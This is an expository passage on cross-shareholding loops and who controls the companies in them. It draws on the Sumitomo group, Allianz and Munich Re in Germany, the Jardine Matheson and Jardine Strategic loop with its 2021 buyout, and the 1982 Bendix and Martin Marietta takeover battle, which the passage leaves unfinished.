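Japan's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, calculated an average mutual holding of 27.5 per cent for the Sumitomo group in 1989. The average for all six groups was 21.6 per cent, and Mitsubishi, the most tightly linked, reached only 35.5 per cent. These figures cover only the core companies, and Iwai expects that including subsidiaries and lesser members would raise them considerably.

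A holding of 27.5 per cent wins a vote, even if all other shareholders oppose it, when less than 55 per cent of all the shares take part. With a full turnout, the group would need allies with a little over 22.5 per cent. Japanese companies had such allies in their "stable shareholders", whom the management expected to refuse a raider's offer. They included banks, insurers, suppliers and customers that wanted to keep doing business with the company. In the 1993 survey that put the average mutual holding at 23.4 per cent, stable holdings averaged 61 per cent. About 84 per cent of the companies believed that stable shareholders owned more than half of their stock.

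The companies were judging their own shareholders' loyalty and might have misjudged it, but few outsiders tested it. Iwai counts three takeover bids in Japan from 1971 to 1990, compared with 1,032 reported in America between 1985 and 1990 alone. He attributes the difference to cross-ownership. Cross-ownership probably did deter bidders, but other features of an economy can also keep takeovers rare. In his figures for the late 1980s, completed mergers and similar deals were even rarer in Germany than in Japan, relative to the size of the stock market.

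Stable shareholders protected managers from outsiders but did not settle who would prevail inside the group. The heads of the twenty core companies belonged to a Presidents' Club, and Iwai mentions meetings at which group companies shared important information. The club brought together the people who controlled most of the looped votes, so it was a natural place to agree on how to use them. But company law gave the club no power of its own to appoint a director or commit a member company's money. Those decisions belonged to each company's shareholders and board, though according to Okumura the president normally chose the directors and his successor himself.

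Iwai argues that if the managers of all the other companies agreed, they could muster enough shares to oust a president who had embarrassed the group. His example is the Mitsukoshi department store, a member of the Mitsui group, whose autocratic president had become involved in scandals. In 1982 an influential director, a former president of Mitsui Bank, initiated his removal to save the whole group's reputation. Mitsukoshi's own board made the decision at a meeting, without a shareholder vote. The case shows that a president could be removed even when no outsider could challenge him, though Iwai says the effectiveness of such pressure needs more systematic study.

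The banks also had influence over the members as lenders. A company's main bank watched its finances, reviewed its investment plans and could send in its own people if the company got into trouble. A bank that also supplied loans therefore had more influence than a 5 per cent stake suggests. Iwai doubts that this supervision solved the problem of control, because the bank had its own interests and somebody would have to supervise its managers too. At Sumitomo, the companies the bank watched were also among its shareholders.

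Franks, Mayer and colleagues, using figures up to 2020, report in *The case for management managing ownership* that companies still own just over 20 per cent of the shares on the Japanese stock market. But one-way stakes between business partners have replaced many of the mutual ones.

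## Allianz and its shareholders in 1998

Germany also had a network of companies that owned shares in one another, known as Deutschland AG, or Germany Inc. As in the Sumitomo group, banks and insurers were at its centre. In *Das Ende der Deutschland AG*, Andres, Betzer and van den Bongard (2011) trace much of its growth to the years after the Second World War, when lenders converted many reconstruction loans into shareholdings. By 1998 the insurer Allianz had stakes in 35 of the 150 largest listed German companies. Allianz's biggest shareholders were a reinsurer and three banks, and it owned shares in all four.

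### Who owned Allianz

In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) looked for the ultimate owners of 691 companies in 27 rich countries. They treated anyone with more than 20 per cent of the votes as a controlling shareholder. If that shareholder was itself a company, they looked for a controlling shareholder behind it. For Allianz, the most valuable German company in their data, the search led back to Allianz itself. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, held 25 per cent of Allianz, and Allianz held 25 per cent of Munich Re.

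| Shareholder | Stake in Allianz | Allianz's stake in the shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 25% | 25% |
| Dresdner Bank | 10% | 22.5% |
| Bayerische Hypotheken- und Wechsel-Bank | 10% | 22.6% |
| Deutsche Bank | 10% | 5% |
| Bayerische Vereinsbank | 5% | none listed |
| Finck family | 5% | – |
| Others | 35% | – |

Dresdner Bank also owned 10 per cent of Munich Re. Levy and Szafarz reuse these figures and date them to 1998, although La Porta and colleagues took most of their German data from 1995. The main stakes had hardly changed by 1998. According to Andres and colleagues, Allianz and Munich Re still owned 25 per cent of each other that year, Deutsche Bank had 9.31 per cent of Allianz's votes, and Allianz had 5.03 per cent of Deutsche Bank.

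The four companies in loops with Allianz together held 55 per cent of it, a majority at any turnout. The group was not a majority-closed loop, because its members held only 35 per cent of Munich Re and less than a quarter of each bank. But turnout at shareholder meetings was low, averaging 61 per cent in 1998 at the thirty companies in Germany's main share index. At that turnout, Allianz and Dresdner Bank would together have had 57 per cent of the votes at Munich Re.

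A large German company has two boards. Shareholders and employees each elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. The managers decide how to vote the shares that the company owns in others. Allianz's managers could therefore vote on who sat on Munich Re's supervisory board. That board appointed Munich Re's managers, who could in turn vote on Allianz's supervisory board, which appointed Allianz's managers. Shareholders needed a three-quarters majority to dismiss a supervisory board member early. Each insurer owned 25 per cent of the other, so it could block such a dismissal there unless every share was represented at the meeting.

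Allianz got back much less money than power through the loops. If every company in the table had passed on the dividends it received, about 12 per cent of the dividends Allianz paid would have returned to it.

La Porta and colleagues considered three ways to classify Allianz. They could call it widely held, because it "controls its controlling shareholder", say that Munich Re, a widely held financial institution, controlled it, or put it in a miscellaneous category. They chose the first, and mention only four such disputed cases in their sample, including Munich Re. They point out that the managers of a widely held company do not answer to any ultimate owner. Under either of the first two labels, then, managers control Allianz, whether its own or Munich Re's.

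### Two attempts to name the controller

In 2008, Dorofeenko and colleagues tried to identify a single controller. According to Levy and Szafarz, Dorofeenko's group assumed that at most one ultimate shareholder (a shareholder with no shareholders of its own in the data) was in control. The group found that any of the ultimate shareholders could be the controller, and concluded that control probably lay with the companies in the loops.

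Several answers to who controlled Allianz are possible, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the family and the fund. The Finck family's 5 per cent makes a majority when combined with the 55 per cent held by the four companies in the loops, but so does Bayerische Vereinsbank's stake. Whether either controlled Allianz depends on whose wishes the managers of the four companies followed.

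Levy and Szafarz instead scored every participant with their version of the Banzhaf index. Allianz had an index of 59.4 per cent in itself, compared with 35.9 per cent for Munich Re, just under 8 per cent for each of the three banks in loops with Allianz, and 5.0 per cent each for the Finck family and Bayerische Vereinsbank. The scores need not add up to 100. They then removed the loops by setting Allianz's stakes in its shareholders and Dresdner Bank's stake in Munich Re to zero. Allianz's index fell to zero and Munich Re's rose to 81.3 per cent.

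The figure without loops is easy to check by hand. Small shareholders cancel each other out in the model, so the six named shareholders, who hold 65 per cent, decide the result. Munich Re loses only if all three of the larger banks and at least one of the two 5 per cent holders oppose it. Its vote changes the result in 26 of the 32 possible combinations of the other five votes, or 81.3 per cent.

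### How the loops give Allianz its score

With the loops included, there are seven participants and 128 combinations of initial answers. For each combination, the program runs the model's randomly ordered meetings many times and counts how often Allianz's final answer matches each participant's initial one. The index is twice the excess of this match rate over 50 per cent, so a participant whose answer matches only as often as chance would predict scores zero. Allianz ends with its own initial answer in about 80 per cent of the runs, which gives it an index of 59.4.

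The result depends mainly on the even split among small shareholders, which means that whichever side holds more shares among the named shareholders always wins, however small their stakes. Allianz is the only named shareholder of each of the three banks in the loops, and at Munich Re its 25 per cent outweighs Dresdner Bank's 10. Each of these four companies therefore adopts Allianz's current answer whenever it holds a meeting, and then votes for that answer at Allianz.

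Allianz's index depends on the order of the companies' meetings as well as on the stakes. If Allianz always met first, its shareholders would vote according to their own initial answers, and the indices would be the same as without the loops: zero for Allianz and 81.3 per cent for Munich Re. If Allianz always met last, all four companies would already have adopted its answer, and its index would be 100 per cent. Its published index of 59.4 per cent is an average over these orders and the ones in between. In the model, Allianz gets its way about 62 per cent of the time when the two insurers start on opposite sides, and they almost always win when they start on the same side.

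The even split is also the weakest part of the model. It assumes that the owners of the other 95 per cent of Deutsche Bank always cancel each other out, so Allianz's 5 per cent decides every vote there. Levy and Szafarz acknowledge in a footnote that the even split probably inflates Allianz's score. Their data leave out the other owners of Allianz's shareholders, so the program treats those owners as small shareholders and splits their votes evenly. They add that an even split may be unrealistic in a takeover, when small shareholders can agree on a plan before the meeting.

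Correcting the treatment of Deutsche Bank alone makes little difference. If the bank votes independently under the same rules, Allianz's index is still about 55 per cent. If all three banks vote independently, the index falls to about 41 per cent, the same as Munich Re's. The two insurers then share equally the power that Munich Re would have had without the loops. The model is therefore good evidence that Allianz had some power over itself, but weaker evidence for Levy and Szafarz's conclusion that it was "its own majority controller".

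### How the shares were voted

In practice the votes of small shareholders did not cancel out, because banks cast many of them. Boehmer (1999), in *Corporate governance in Germany*, explains that investors typically kept their shares on deposit with a bank and gave it a general authority to vote them. He reports a study by Baums and Fraune of 24 large companies in which more than half of the shares were widely held. In 1992 banks controlled 84 per cent of the votes present at these companies' meetings, although they owned only about 7 per cent of the equity. Customers' shares supplied 61 per cent of the votes present, the banks' own shares 13 per cent, and investment funds that depended on the banks 10 per cent.

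The five largest banks also together held a majority of the votes at each other's meetings. Baums and Fraune found that banks usually voted with management. On average, 99.8 per cent of the votes present approved the legally required agenda items. Proposals that management opposed received between 0.35 and 7.74 per cent.

These findings undermine the model's treatment of Deutsche Bank and Dresdner Bank, two of the country's biggest banks. At Deutsche Bank's meeting, the votes the large banks controlled would easily have outweighed Allianz's 5 per cent. The model therefore gives Allianz too much power over the banks. It also understates how safe managers were in general, because many of the votes it treats as neutral went to whoever was already in office. Banks probably also voted on behalf of Allianz's small shareholders, which would have further strengthened Allianz's managers as long as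 the banks supported them.

Baums and Fraune's figures show that the institutions with the largest blocks of votes rarely voted against the management. Near-unanimous votes do not prove a bargain between managers, since satisfied shareholders also vote for the management and dissatisfied ones can sell. The figures also come from companies with more scattered ownership than Allianz, and they do not show how Munich Re voted its quarter of Allianz.

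Seats on supervisory boards followed a similar pattern. In 1995 financial institutions held 19 per cent of the shareholders' seats at the hundred largest companies. This was about twice their share of the equity, even without counting seats held by managers of other companies that banks controlled. Boehmer cites further research finding that banks had more seats where they owned more shares, and also where they voted more shares for customers. A bank could therefore have a say in appointing and supervising managers largely because it voted shares that its customers owned.

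Allianz and Munich Re had more reasons to stay on good terms than the votes at Allianz's own meeting. Andres and colleagues report that in 1998 Allianz owned 50.3 per cent of its life insurance company and Munich Re owned 40.6 per cent. Allianz, the life insurer and Munich Re each held a quarter of a holding company, which owned 36 per cent of the voting shares in the engineering group MAN. By Andres and colleagues' method of tracing control, Allianz had 36 per cent of the control rights in MAN but was entitled to only about 12 per cent of its profits.

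### Critics and defenders of the German system

Boehmer writes that cross-holdings promote "voting cartels", in which managements vote for each other at annual meetings. He refers readers to Michael Adams and Ekkehard Wenger, among others, for cases of ownership structures that concentrate control in a few hands. Kaserer and Wenger subtitled *The German System of Corporate Governance* (1998) "A Model Which Should not be Imitated".

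The critics also worried about what large shareholders could take from small ones. German law in effect allowed a coalition with 75 per cent of the votes to make the remaining shareholders a binding offer below the market price. Wenger and two colleagues found that 39 of 53 offers to minority shareholders were below the previous day's price. In those 39, the shares were worth on average 74 per cent more than the compensation. They did not test whether managers kept each other in office, but their findings show why small shareholders might worry about large ones acting together.

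Cross-holdings also made the German stock market look larger, because some value was counted twice. Boehmer quotes an estimate by Prowse that listed German shares were worth 29 per cent of the country's annual output, but only 14 per cent after adjusting for cross-holdings. The adjustment cut the German figure by about half, almost the same proportion as in Japan, but reduced Britain's only from 90 to 81 per cent.

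Defenders of the network saw it as a way for companies to coordinate. Beyer (2002), in *Deutschland AG a.D*, describes their argument that close ties and long-term finance suited companies that made high-quality products and improved them gradually. A seat on the supervisory board gave a bank more information than the published accounts and a better chance to intervene in a crisis. This lowered the bank's risk, and the bank could pass on part of the benefit as cheaper loans. On this view, the people at the centre of the network considered the interests of the wider economy as well as those of their own companies.

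This defends how managers used their influence, and largely accepts that they had influence beyond their own companies. The evidence on whether they used it well is less clear. Boehmer's survey of the research finds that bank involvement had very little effect on companies' performance. That counts against the strongest claims on both sides, but it doesn't show who gained from the arrangement. He also cites Franks and Mayer's study of changes on German boards, which found no evidence that banks or other large shareholders acted on behalf of the rest.

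The network did not protect every company's managers, because a friendly institution could withdraw its support when its interests changed. When the steelmaker Krupp tried to take over its rival Thyssen in 1997, Deutsche Bank supported the bid while one of the bank's managers sat on Thyssen's supervisory board. Beyer links the bank's behaviour to a split between its traditional lenders and colleagues who saw its future in investment banking, which included advising on takeovers.

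The large financial companies still wanted to decide whether to keep their stakes. According to the political scientist Cioffi, they supported the modernisation of German finance in the 1998 company law reform but blocked a proposal to make them sell their cross-holdings.

### Managers without a dominant family

Allianz had no shareholder like the family in Bebchuk and colleagues' theory, whose nominees run the companies and vote the shares they hold in each other on the family's behalf. The Finck family owned 5 per cent of Allianz, and its index in the model is no higher than its stake. Any further power must have come from the family's personal influence over the managers, which cannot be inferred from the shareholdings.

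Allianz's managers did not need such a family to protect them. Shareholders outside the loops had 45 per cent of the votes at Allianz, so even together they could not replace the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board if the four companies opposed them. The four companies could replace them if they acted together. Allianz's managers were secure as long as the managers of Munich Re and the three banks supported them, and they could offer Allianz's votes in those companies in return. Those votes were valuable to Munich Re, where Allianz was the largest named shareholder, but much less valuable to Deutsche Bank.

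Allianz's managers shared control with the managers of the companies that owned it, most importantly Munich Re's, much as the presidents of the Sumitomo companies shared control with each other. It is therefore misleading to say that Allianz controlled itself, if this means that its managers could ignore everyone else. Levy and Szafarz are right that the loops strengthened managers against outside shareholders, but the managers still depended on each other. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2023), a later tax reform was meant to dissolve the network. It let companies sell their stakes tax-free from 2002, and the large financial institutions sold most of theirs.

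## Jardine Matheson and Jardine Strategic, 1986 to 2022

Jardine Matheson is a trading house founded in 1832 that grew into a group of property, supermarket, hotel and car businesses in China and Southeast Asia. Unlike Allianz, which had no dominant family behind its managers, Jardine Matheson had been run by the Keswick family for 125 years by 2000, according to The Royal Gazette's *Bid to change management of legendary HK trading house fails*. The family owned far less than a majority of the shares, but for more than thirty years a loop of shareholdings between the group's two main holding companies, Jardine Matheson and Jardine Strategic, protected its control. Both companies were registered in Bermuda and open to public investors.

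### How the loop grew

Henry Keswick set up Jardine Strategic in 1986, according to Asian Century Stocks' *A new era for Jardine Matheson*, and it and Jardine Matheson held shares in each other. Jennifer Hughes of Reuters writes that this was meant to ward off corporate raiders, investors who buy control of a company against its managers' wishes. When Jardine Matheson (2021) announced the end of the cross-shareholding, it said more mildly that the arrangement had helped to ensure the group's "long-term stability".

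The stakes grew over time. The 2000 figures below come from the South China Morning Post's *Challenge to Keswick family grip on Jardines defeated*, the 2001 figures from Webb-site's *Jardine's Back Door* (2001), and the later figures from the company.

| Date | Jardine Matheson's stake in Jardine Strategic | Jardine Strategic's stake in Jardine Matheson |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 61% | 40.2% |
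| May 2001 | 74% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 84.9% | 59.3% |
| March 2022 | 100% | 59.8% |

Buybacks can tighten a loop even if neither company buys more of the other. When a company buys some of its own shares and cancels them, everyone who did not sell owns a larger fraction of the company. Jardine Matheson's buyback programme in 2000 cost $908.7 million, as The Royal Gazette's *Jardine shareholders vow to fight on* reported. Jardine Strategic cast about 326 million votes at Jardine Matheson's annual meeting that year and 323 million at the next, so it held about as many shares as before, but its stake had risen from 40 to 51 per cent. Analysts saw the programme as a way to buy out discontented shareholders at a premium. Shareholders who refused to sell helped to pay for the programme, because the money came from the company, and looped votes then made up a larger share of the total.

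### What the outside shareholders owned

In early 2021, outside shareholders owned 41 per cent of Jardine Matheson and 15 per cent of Jardine Strategic. Suppose that Jardine Matheson paid out 100 and both companies passed on whatever they received. Jardine Matheson's outsiders would get 41 immediately and Jardine Strategic would get 59. Jardine Strategic would pay about 9 of this to its own outsiders and return about 50 to Jardine Matheson, which would pay it out again. Each round is about half the size of the one before, so the fraction that finally reaches Jardine Matheson's outsiders is

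0.41 / (1 − 0.59 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

Jardine Strategic's outside shareholders get the other 18 per cent. Jardine Matheson's accounts give almost the same split. The company calculated its 2020 earnings per share using 368 million shares, a figure that allowed for the indirect claim of Jardine Strategic's outside shareholders. Jardine Matheson's own outside shareholders held an average of 304 million shares, or 83 per cent of that figure.

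Jardine Strategic's outside shareholders had a larger claim on the profits of the businesses it owned, including Hongkong Land, the Dairy Farm supermarkets and the Mandarin Oriental hotels, in which it held majority stakes. By the same method, they would eventually receive 30% of what Jardine Strategic paid out, and Jardine Matheson's outside shareholders would receive the other 70%.

The outsiders therefore held all of the cash-flow rights together, but could not win a vote at either company. In Levy and Szafarz's model, each would have a power index of zero. This includes the Keswicks, whose own shares were outside the loop, but who could choose the companies' initial answers.

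### The family's shares and seats

In 2001, Webb-site put the combined holding of Henry Keswick, his brother Simon, their relative Percy Weatherall and related trusts at 7 per cent of Jardine Matheson. Because of the loop, this entitled them to about 11 per cent of whatever the company paid out. Webb-site assumed that two other shareholders, with 7.7 per cent between them, would side with management. They were the 1947 Trust, which pays part of its income to senior executives, and a subsidiary that held shares for staff options. Together, the family and these allies had 14.7 per cent, less than the 15.9 per cent held by the American fund manager Brandes Investment Partners and companies controlled by the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing.

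The family's position on the boards was much stronger. In 2000 Henry Keswick chaired both companies, Weatherall was Jardine Matheson's managing director, and most directors sat on both boards. Many of the people who decided how Jardine Strategic voted its shares in Jardine Matheson were therefore Jardine Matheson's own directors.

By March 2022 the family held three of the twelve seats on Jardine Matheson's board, according to the company's *Annual Report 2021*. Ben Keswick was executive chairman, and Adam Keswick and Weatherall were directors. The board appointed new directors, who had to stand for election at the next annual meeting. After that, a third of the directors retired each year and could seek re-election. The company's rules exempted the chairman and the managing director, so a Keswick who became chairman did not have to face regular re-election.

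Jardine Matheson also had its own Bermuda statute, passed in 1988, and its own takeover code, modelled on London's. The code restricted the board as well as protecting it. Webb-site quotes a provision in Jardine Strategic's almost identical code that barred directors from frustrating a genuine takeover offer without shareholders' approval. Bermuda law helped the family most by letting a subsidiary such as Jardine Strategic own and vote a majority of its parent's shares, which many countries did not allow.

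### Brandes challenges the loop

Brandes first presented its case against the loop to Jardine Matheson's managing director in December 1997, arguing that the structure created conflicts of interest and kept the share price low. By 2000 it owned 8 per cent of Jardine Matheson and 2 per cent of Jardine Strategic, and it proposed six resolutions for Jardine Matheson's annual meeting in June. According to the South China Morning Post's *Keswick control challenged*, the resolutions would have barred directors who sat on both boards from voting Jardine Strategic's shares on matters involving Jardine Matheson. Another would have instructed the directors to consider buying the rest of Jardine Strategic, without regard to whether this would make a takeover easier.

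Brandes lost, and lost again with a new set of proposals in May 2001. The Royal Gazette's reports, including *Keswick family keeps control*, give the main figures in the table, and the rest follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| | June 2000 | May 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for ending the loop | 140 million | 66 million |
| Votes against, outside the loop | 112 million | about 112 million |
| Looped votes against | 326 million | 323 million |
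| Support among all votes cast | 24% | 13% |
| Support without the looped votes | 56% | 37% |

The first vote is the better test of the loop. The resolution needed a simple majority and would have passed if Jardine Strategic had not voted, even with the Keswicks' own shares counted against it. Jardine Strategic owned only 40 per cent of Jardine Matheson, but because turnout was 72 per cent, it cast 56 per cent of the votes. The South China Morning Post excluded Jardine Strategic's shares and those of directors, a management trust and other known allies. By its count, at most 25 million votes opposed the proposals and an average of 125.7 million supported them, so independent shareholders backed Brandes by at least five to one.

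These shareholders were voting on the structure, not on whether to dismiss the Keswicks. Brent Woods, the Brandes partner who led the campaign, told Reuters that he was not trying to exclude the current management from the company's future.

In 2001 Brandes proposed a binding resolution that would have forced Jardine Matheson to make an offer for the rest of Jardine Strategic by the end of September. The resolution needed 75 per cent of the votes, and Brandes would have fallen well short even if the looped shares had been excluded. By its own count, Brandes had just over 51 per cent support if the 1947 Trust and a trust for executives' shares were also excluded. But if Jardine Strategic had voted in favour, the resolution would have passed with more than 77 per cent.

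Brandes's lawyer said that as many shareholders had supported the proposals as in 2000, and blamed the worse result on the companies' purchases of each other's shares. The vote counts do not support this explanation, because the looped vote was almost unchanged while the number of shares voted in favour fell by more than half. The buyback may still have caused the worse result by giving unhappy shareholders a chance to sell.

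Webb-site thought the takeover code might provide grounds for excluding the looped votes. If the resolution passed, Jardine Strategic's shareholders would receive an offer, so its board might be breaking the code by using its shares in Jardine Matheson to vote the resolution down. Webb-site suggested asking the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervised the code, to disregard those votes. But it also calculated that the family and its allies had more than a quarter of the remaining votes, enough to block the resolution if they voted together. Jardine Strategic again voted its shares against Brandes.

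Henry Keswick defended the loop in a statement that Jardine Matheson (2001) published on the day of the second vote. He called it "a crucial element of stability" that let managers concentrate on their businesses in a volatile region. He also pointed out that the structure already existed when Brandes invested, and that shareholders' returns had averaged 20 per cent a year over the past three years. Li Ka-shing's two main companies had done better, at about 21 and 26 per cent, but most other Asian conglomerates had done worse. Good returns do not show that the loop was needed to achieve them. On control, Keswick said that "the final decisions must rest with the Board".

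### Stake, seats or loop

In the 2000 vote, most of the votes outside the loop went against the board, and Jardine Strategic's shares reversed the result. The family's own shares could not have protected it. Its board seats would not have been enough either, because without the votes from the loop, shareholders could have replaced the directors, at least in principle.

But the Keswicks, like any family that controls companies through shares the companies hold in each other, depended on the loyalty of whoever voted those shares. In 2022, nine of Jardine Matheson's twelve directors came from outside the family.

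Alasdair Morrison's departure as Jardine Matheson's managing director in early 2000 suggests that managers were not free to turn against the family. The South China Morning Post repeated claims that he had clashed with Henry Keswick, the chairman, after proposing to scrap the loop, and reported that Keswick refused to discuss the matter. If the claims are true, Keswick prevailed over the most senior manager even though his family owned a small part of the company. That would fit Bebchuk and colleagues' view that cross-ownership is a tool for a controlling family better than Levy and Szafarz's view that it empowers managers.

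The executives also had financial reasons to be content. In 2021 the directors received $48.8 million from the 1947 Trust, compared with $10.1 million in fees and benefits from the group. The trust's payments were discretionary, and its income came from Jardine Matheson's dividends. Woods argued that the arrangement was bad for Keswicks without management jobs, who received none of the trust's payments or the executives' pay and options but were hurt by the low share price.

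The cross-shareholding therefore supplied the votes, and the family's board seats, above all the chairmanship, put it in a position to direct them. The family's own stake mattered less in a contested vote, but it may have helped to keep a Keswick as chairman, since the other directors would have had to oppose one of the largest individual shareholders to replace him.

### The buyout of 2021

Twenty years after defeating Brandes, the board adopted a plan much like the one Brandes had proposed. On 8 March 2021 Jardine Matheson offered $33 in cash for each Jardine Strategic share it did not own, about $5.5 billion in all and 20 per cent above the last closing price. Jardine Strategic would amalgamate with a Jardine Matheson subsidiary, and Jardine Strategic's outside shareholders would have to exchange their shares for the cash even if they voted against the plan.

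The amalgamation needed 75 per cent of the votes cast at Jardine Strategic's meeting. Jardine Matheson could vote its own 85 per cent and promised to vote in favour, so the plan would pass even if every other shareholder voted against it. Jardine Matheson's *Recommended Cash Acquisition of Jardine Strategic Holdings Limited* (2021) therefore described approval as "certain to be secured".

Because several directors sat on both boards, Jardine Strategic left the decision to a committee of directors who did not sit on Jardine Matheson's board. The committee took advice from the investment bank Evercore and unanimously found the price fair. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but Jardine Matheson still held 85 per cent of the votes on whether the committee's members stayed on the board.

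Asian Century Stocks estimates that Jardine Strategic's assets were worth $58 a share. By that estimate, the offer was 43 per cent too low if shareholders were entitled to the full value of the assets. However, shares in conglomerates often trade well below that value, and Jardine Strategic's traded at $27.45 before the offer.

The shareholders approved the plan on 12 April 2021, and it took effect two days later. Jardine Matheson now owned all of Jardine Strategic, which still owned more than 59 per cent of Jardine Matheson. The remaining outside shareholders, all in Jardine Matheson, were now entitled to everything the two companies owned but still had only about 40 per cent of the votes. Jardine Matheson planned a vote at its annual meeting in May 2022 on cancelling the looped shares, and later cancelled them.

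### The dispute over fair value

Jardine Strategic's outside shareholders could challenge the price of the buyout but not stop it. Bermuda law lets shareholders who did not vote for an amalgamation ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares. If the court sets a higher value than they received, the amalgamated company has to pay them the difference. Eighty-seven shareholders applied to the court in April 2021.

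Many of the applicants had bought their shares hoping to get more than $33 a share from the court. By the company's count, they had acquired about 84 per cent of their shares after 17 March, when it sent out the notice of the meeting. The company asked the courts to throw out claims on these shares, arguing that the law protected only people who were already shareholders on that date. Bermuda's chief justice refused (Supreme Court of Bermuda, *In the matter of Jardine Strategic Holdings Limited*, 2022), and the Court of Appeal for Bermuda (2023) upheld his decision.

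The company appealed to the Privy Council in London, the final court for Bermuda cases, and lost again in July 2025. The judges held in *Jardine Strategic Limited v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd* (2025) that people who bought shares after the notice could apply too. They reasoned that shareholders dissent by not voting for the plan at the meeting, so the right belongs to those who hold shares at that time. A narrower rule would also have hurt the earlier shareholders, because nobody would have paid them more than $33 for shares that no longer carried the right to a court valuation.

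The company also argued that the court could award late buyers less. The Privy Council rejected this too, ruling that fair value is objective and does not depend on when or why someone bought the shares.

The dissenters did worse in a related case about the company's legal advice on the buyout. Collas Crill's *Jardine Strategic Privy Council rejects efforts to shut dissenters out*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Privy Council abolished a 138-year-old rule that had stopped companies from withholding such advice from their own shareholders. Neither ruling set a fair value for the shares. The courts were not considering whether to undo the buyout, so the dissenters could win only more money.

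### Who is in charge without the loop

Hughes wrote that the Keswick family would own 43 per cent of Jardine Matheson once the looped shares were gone. The company gave that figure for a wider group that included its directors, other members of the founding families, and certain trusts and foundations. The table lists the main holdings separately, using the number of shares in March 2022. It counts trusts shared by the three family directors once, and assumes that the 43 per cent includes the 1947 Trust.

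| Shareholder | Before cancellation | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Jardine Strategic | 59.8% | – |
| The three family directors and their trusts | 7.4% | 18.4% |
| 1947 Trust | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Rest of the founding families' group | about 5% | about 12% |
| Everyone else | about 23% | about 57% |

The group's stake rose from about 17 to 43 per cent without anyone in it needing to buy shares, because cancelling the looped shares made every other stake about two and a half times as large. Cancelling them in 2001 would have left the family and its likely allies with about 30 per cent, and Brandes and Li's companies with 33. The family was therefore in a much better position to give up the loop in 2021, although some of the increase since 2001 may come from the company's wider definition of the group.

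Ending the loop also brought the share price closer to the value of the assets. Hughes estimated that the discount narrowed from about 25 per cent to 10 per cent. This supports Brandes's claim that the loop had held the price down, though the rival conglomerate Swire Pacific had no loop and traded at a 50 per cent discount. Two classes of shares protected Swire's controlling shareholders instead.

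The Keswick family still leads Jardine Matheson. The company's *Annual Report 2025* lists nine directors in March 2026, five of whom the company considers independent. Ben Keswick remains executive chairman, and Adam Keswick is an executive director. Lincoln Pan, who became chief executive in December 2025, came from a private equity firm. In March 2026, the board set up a committee to recommend new directors. Ben Keswick chairs it, and Adam Keswick is one of its three other members.

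Other shareholders can now outvote the family, but only if they are unusually united. If the 43 per cent votes together, it wins any ordinary vote in which fewer than 86 per cent of the shares take part, and turnout in 2000 was 72 per cent. It can also block any resolution that needs a 75 per cent majority. To outvote it on an ordinary resolution, challengers would need more than three quarters of all the other shares. Even the five-to-one support that Brandes had among independent shareholders would not be enough if 70 per cent of them voted.

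## Bendix, Martin Marietta and Health-Chem in the American courts

Jardine Strategic could defeat Brandes's resolutions only because Bermuda law let it vote its shares in its parent. Delaware law bans a majority-owned subsidiary from doing this.

The ban is simple to apply when one company is clearly the parent and the other its subsidiary. If each holds a majority of the other, each is both parent and subsidiary, and it is unclear which one the ban stops from voting. In September 1982 Bendix and Martin Marietta, two American aerospace companies, nearly forced the courts to decide.

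### Two companies bid for each other

Between April and July 1982 Bendix bought just under 5 per cent of Martin Marietta, staying below the level at which federal law required disclosure. On 25 August it announced a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. It first bid $43 a share for about 45 per cent of the company. Bendix's chairman, William Agee, hoped that Martin Marietta's managers would stay on after the takeover.

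Martin Marietta responded five days later with a tender offer for just over half of Bendix. United Technologies, which sided with Martin Marietta, then bid for Bendix too. Young, the federal judge in Maryland who heard part of the dispute, sets out the dates and prices in *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Bendix Corp* (1982).

| Bidder | Target | Offer announced | Stake and price | Earliest purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
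| Bendix | Martin Marietta | 25 August | 52.7% bought at $48 a share | 17 September |
| Martin Marietta | Bendix | 30 August | 50.3% sought at $75 a share | midnight, 22 September |
| United Technologies | Bendix | 7 September | 50.3% sought at $75, later $85 | midnight, 28 September |

By 22 September, Bendix had more than 58 per cent of Martin Marietta and hoped to reach 70 per cent within days. Shareholders had already offered Martin Marietta about three quarters of Bendix's stock by 9 September.

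Both offers put pressure on shareholders to sell. Each bidder would pay cash for about half of the other company's shares, then force the remaining shareholders to exchange theirs for shares in the bidder. Bendix planned to give 0.82 of its own shares for each remaining Martin Marietta share. Shareholders who refused the cash risked receiving only the bidder's shares, so selling could make sense even for those who thought the companies should leave each other alone.

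Bendix called Martin Marietta's offer a "scorched earth" tactic and asked Young to stop it. He refused on 22 September, holding that federal law required bidders to disclose the risks but did not let judges decide whether an offer was fair. Martin Marietta had disclosed the risks bluntly, warning in its offer document that each company might become a large shareholder in the other and that the money spent on each other's shares would damage its credit rating. Two days later, the law firm Wachtell Lipton told its clients in *Takeovers Counter Tender Offers and Scorched Earth* (1982) that a company could lawfully answer a takeover bid with a bid of its own.

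### The race to vote first

Bendix owned most of Martin Marietta by then but did not control it, because Martin Marietta's old directors were still in office. Bendix needed a shareholder vote to replace them. Martin Marietta was a Maryland company, and Maryland law required a meeting with at least ten days' notice unless all the shareholders agreed in writing. Bendix was a Delaware company, and Delaware law let the holders of a majority of the shares replace directors immediately by written consent, unless the company's charter forbade it.

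Martin Marietta could therefore buy its shares later than Bendix and still vote first. It said in its offer document that it would probably be able to control Bendix before Bendix could control it. If it had bought a majority of Bendix on 23 September and replaced the board that day, the new directors could have voted Bendix's 58 per cent of Martin Marietta to keep Martin Marietta's directors in office. If Bendix had voted first, it could have installed directors at Martin Marietta who would use that company's shares in Bendix to support Agee. The company whose board faced a vote first would lose, as in the model of two companies that own all of each other.

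Bendix and Martin Marietta both tried to change their bylaws to make a takeover harder, and they also fought over meeting dates. Bendix had called a special shareholder meeting for 21 September. Martin Marietta proposed adjourning it until 11 October, and Bendix's management intended to leave that proposal out of the papers it sent to shareholders, according to a letter from the SEC (1982), the American securities regulator.

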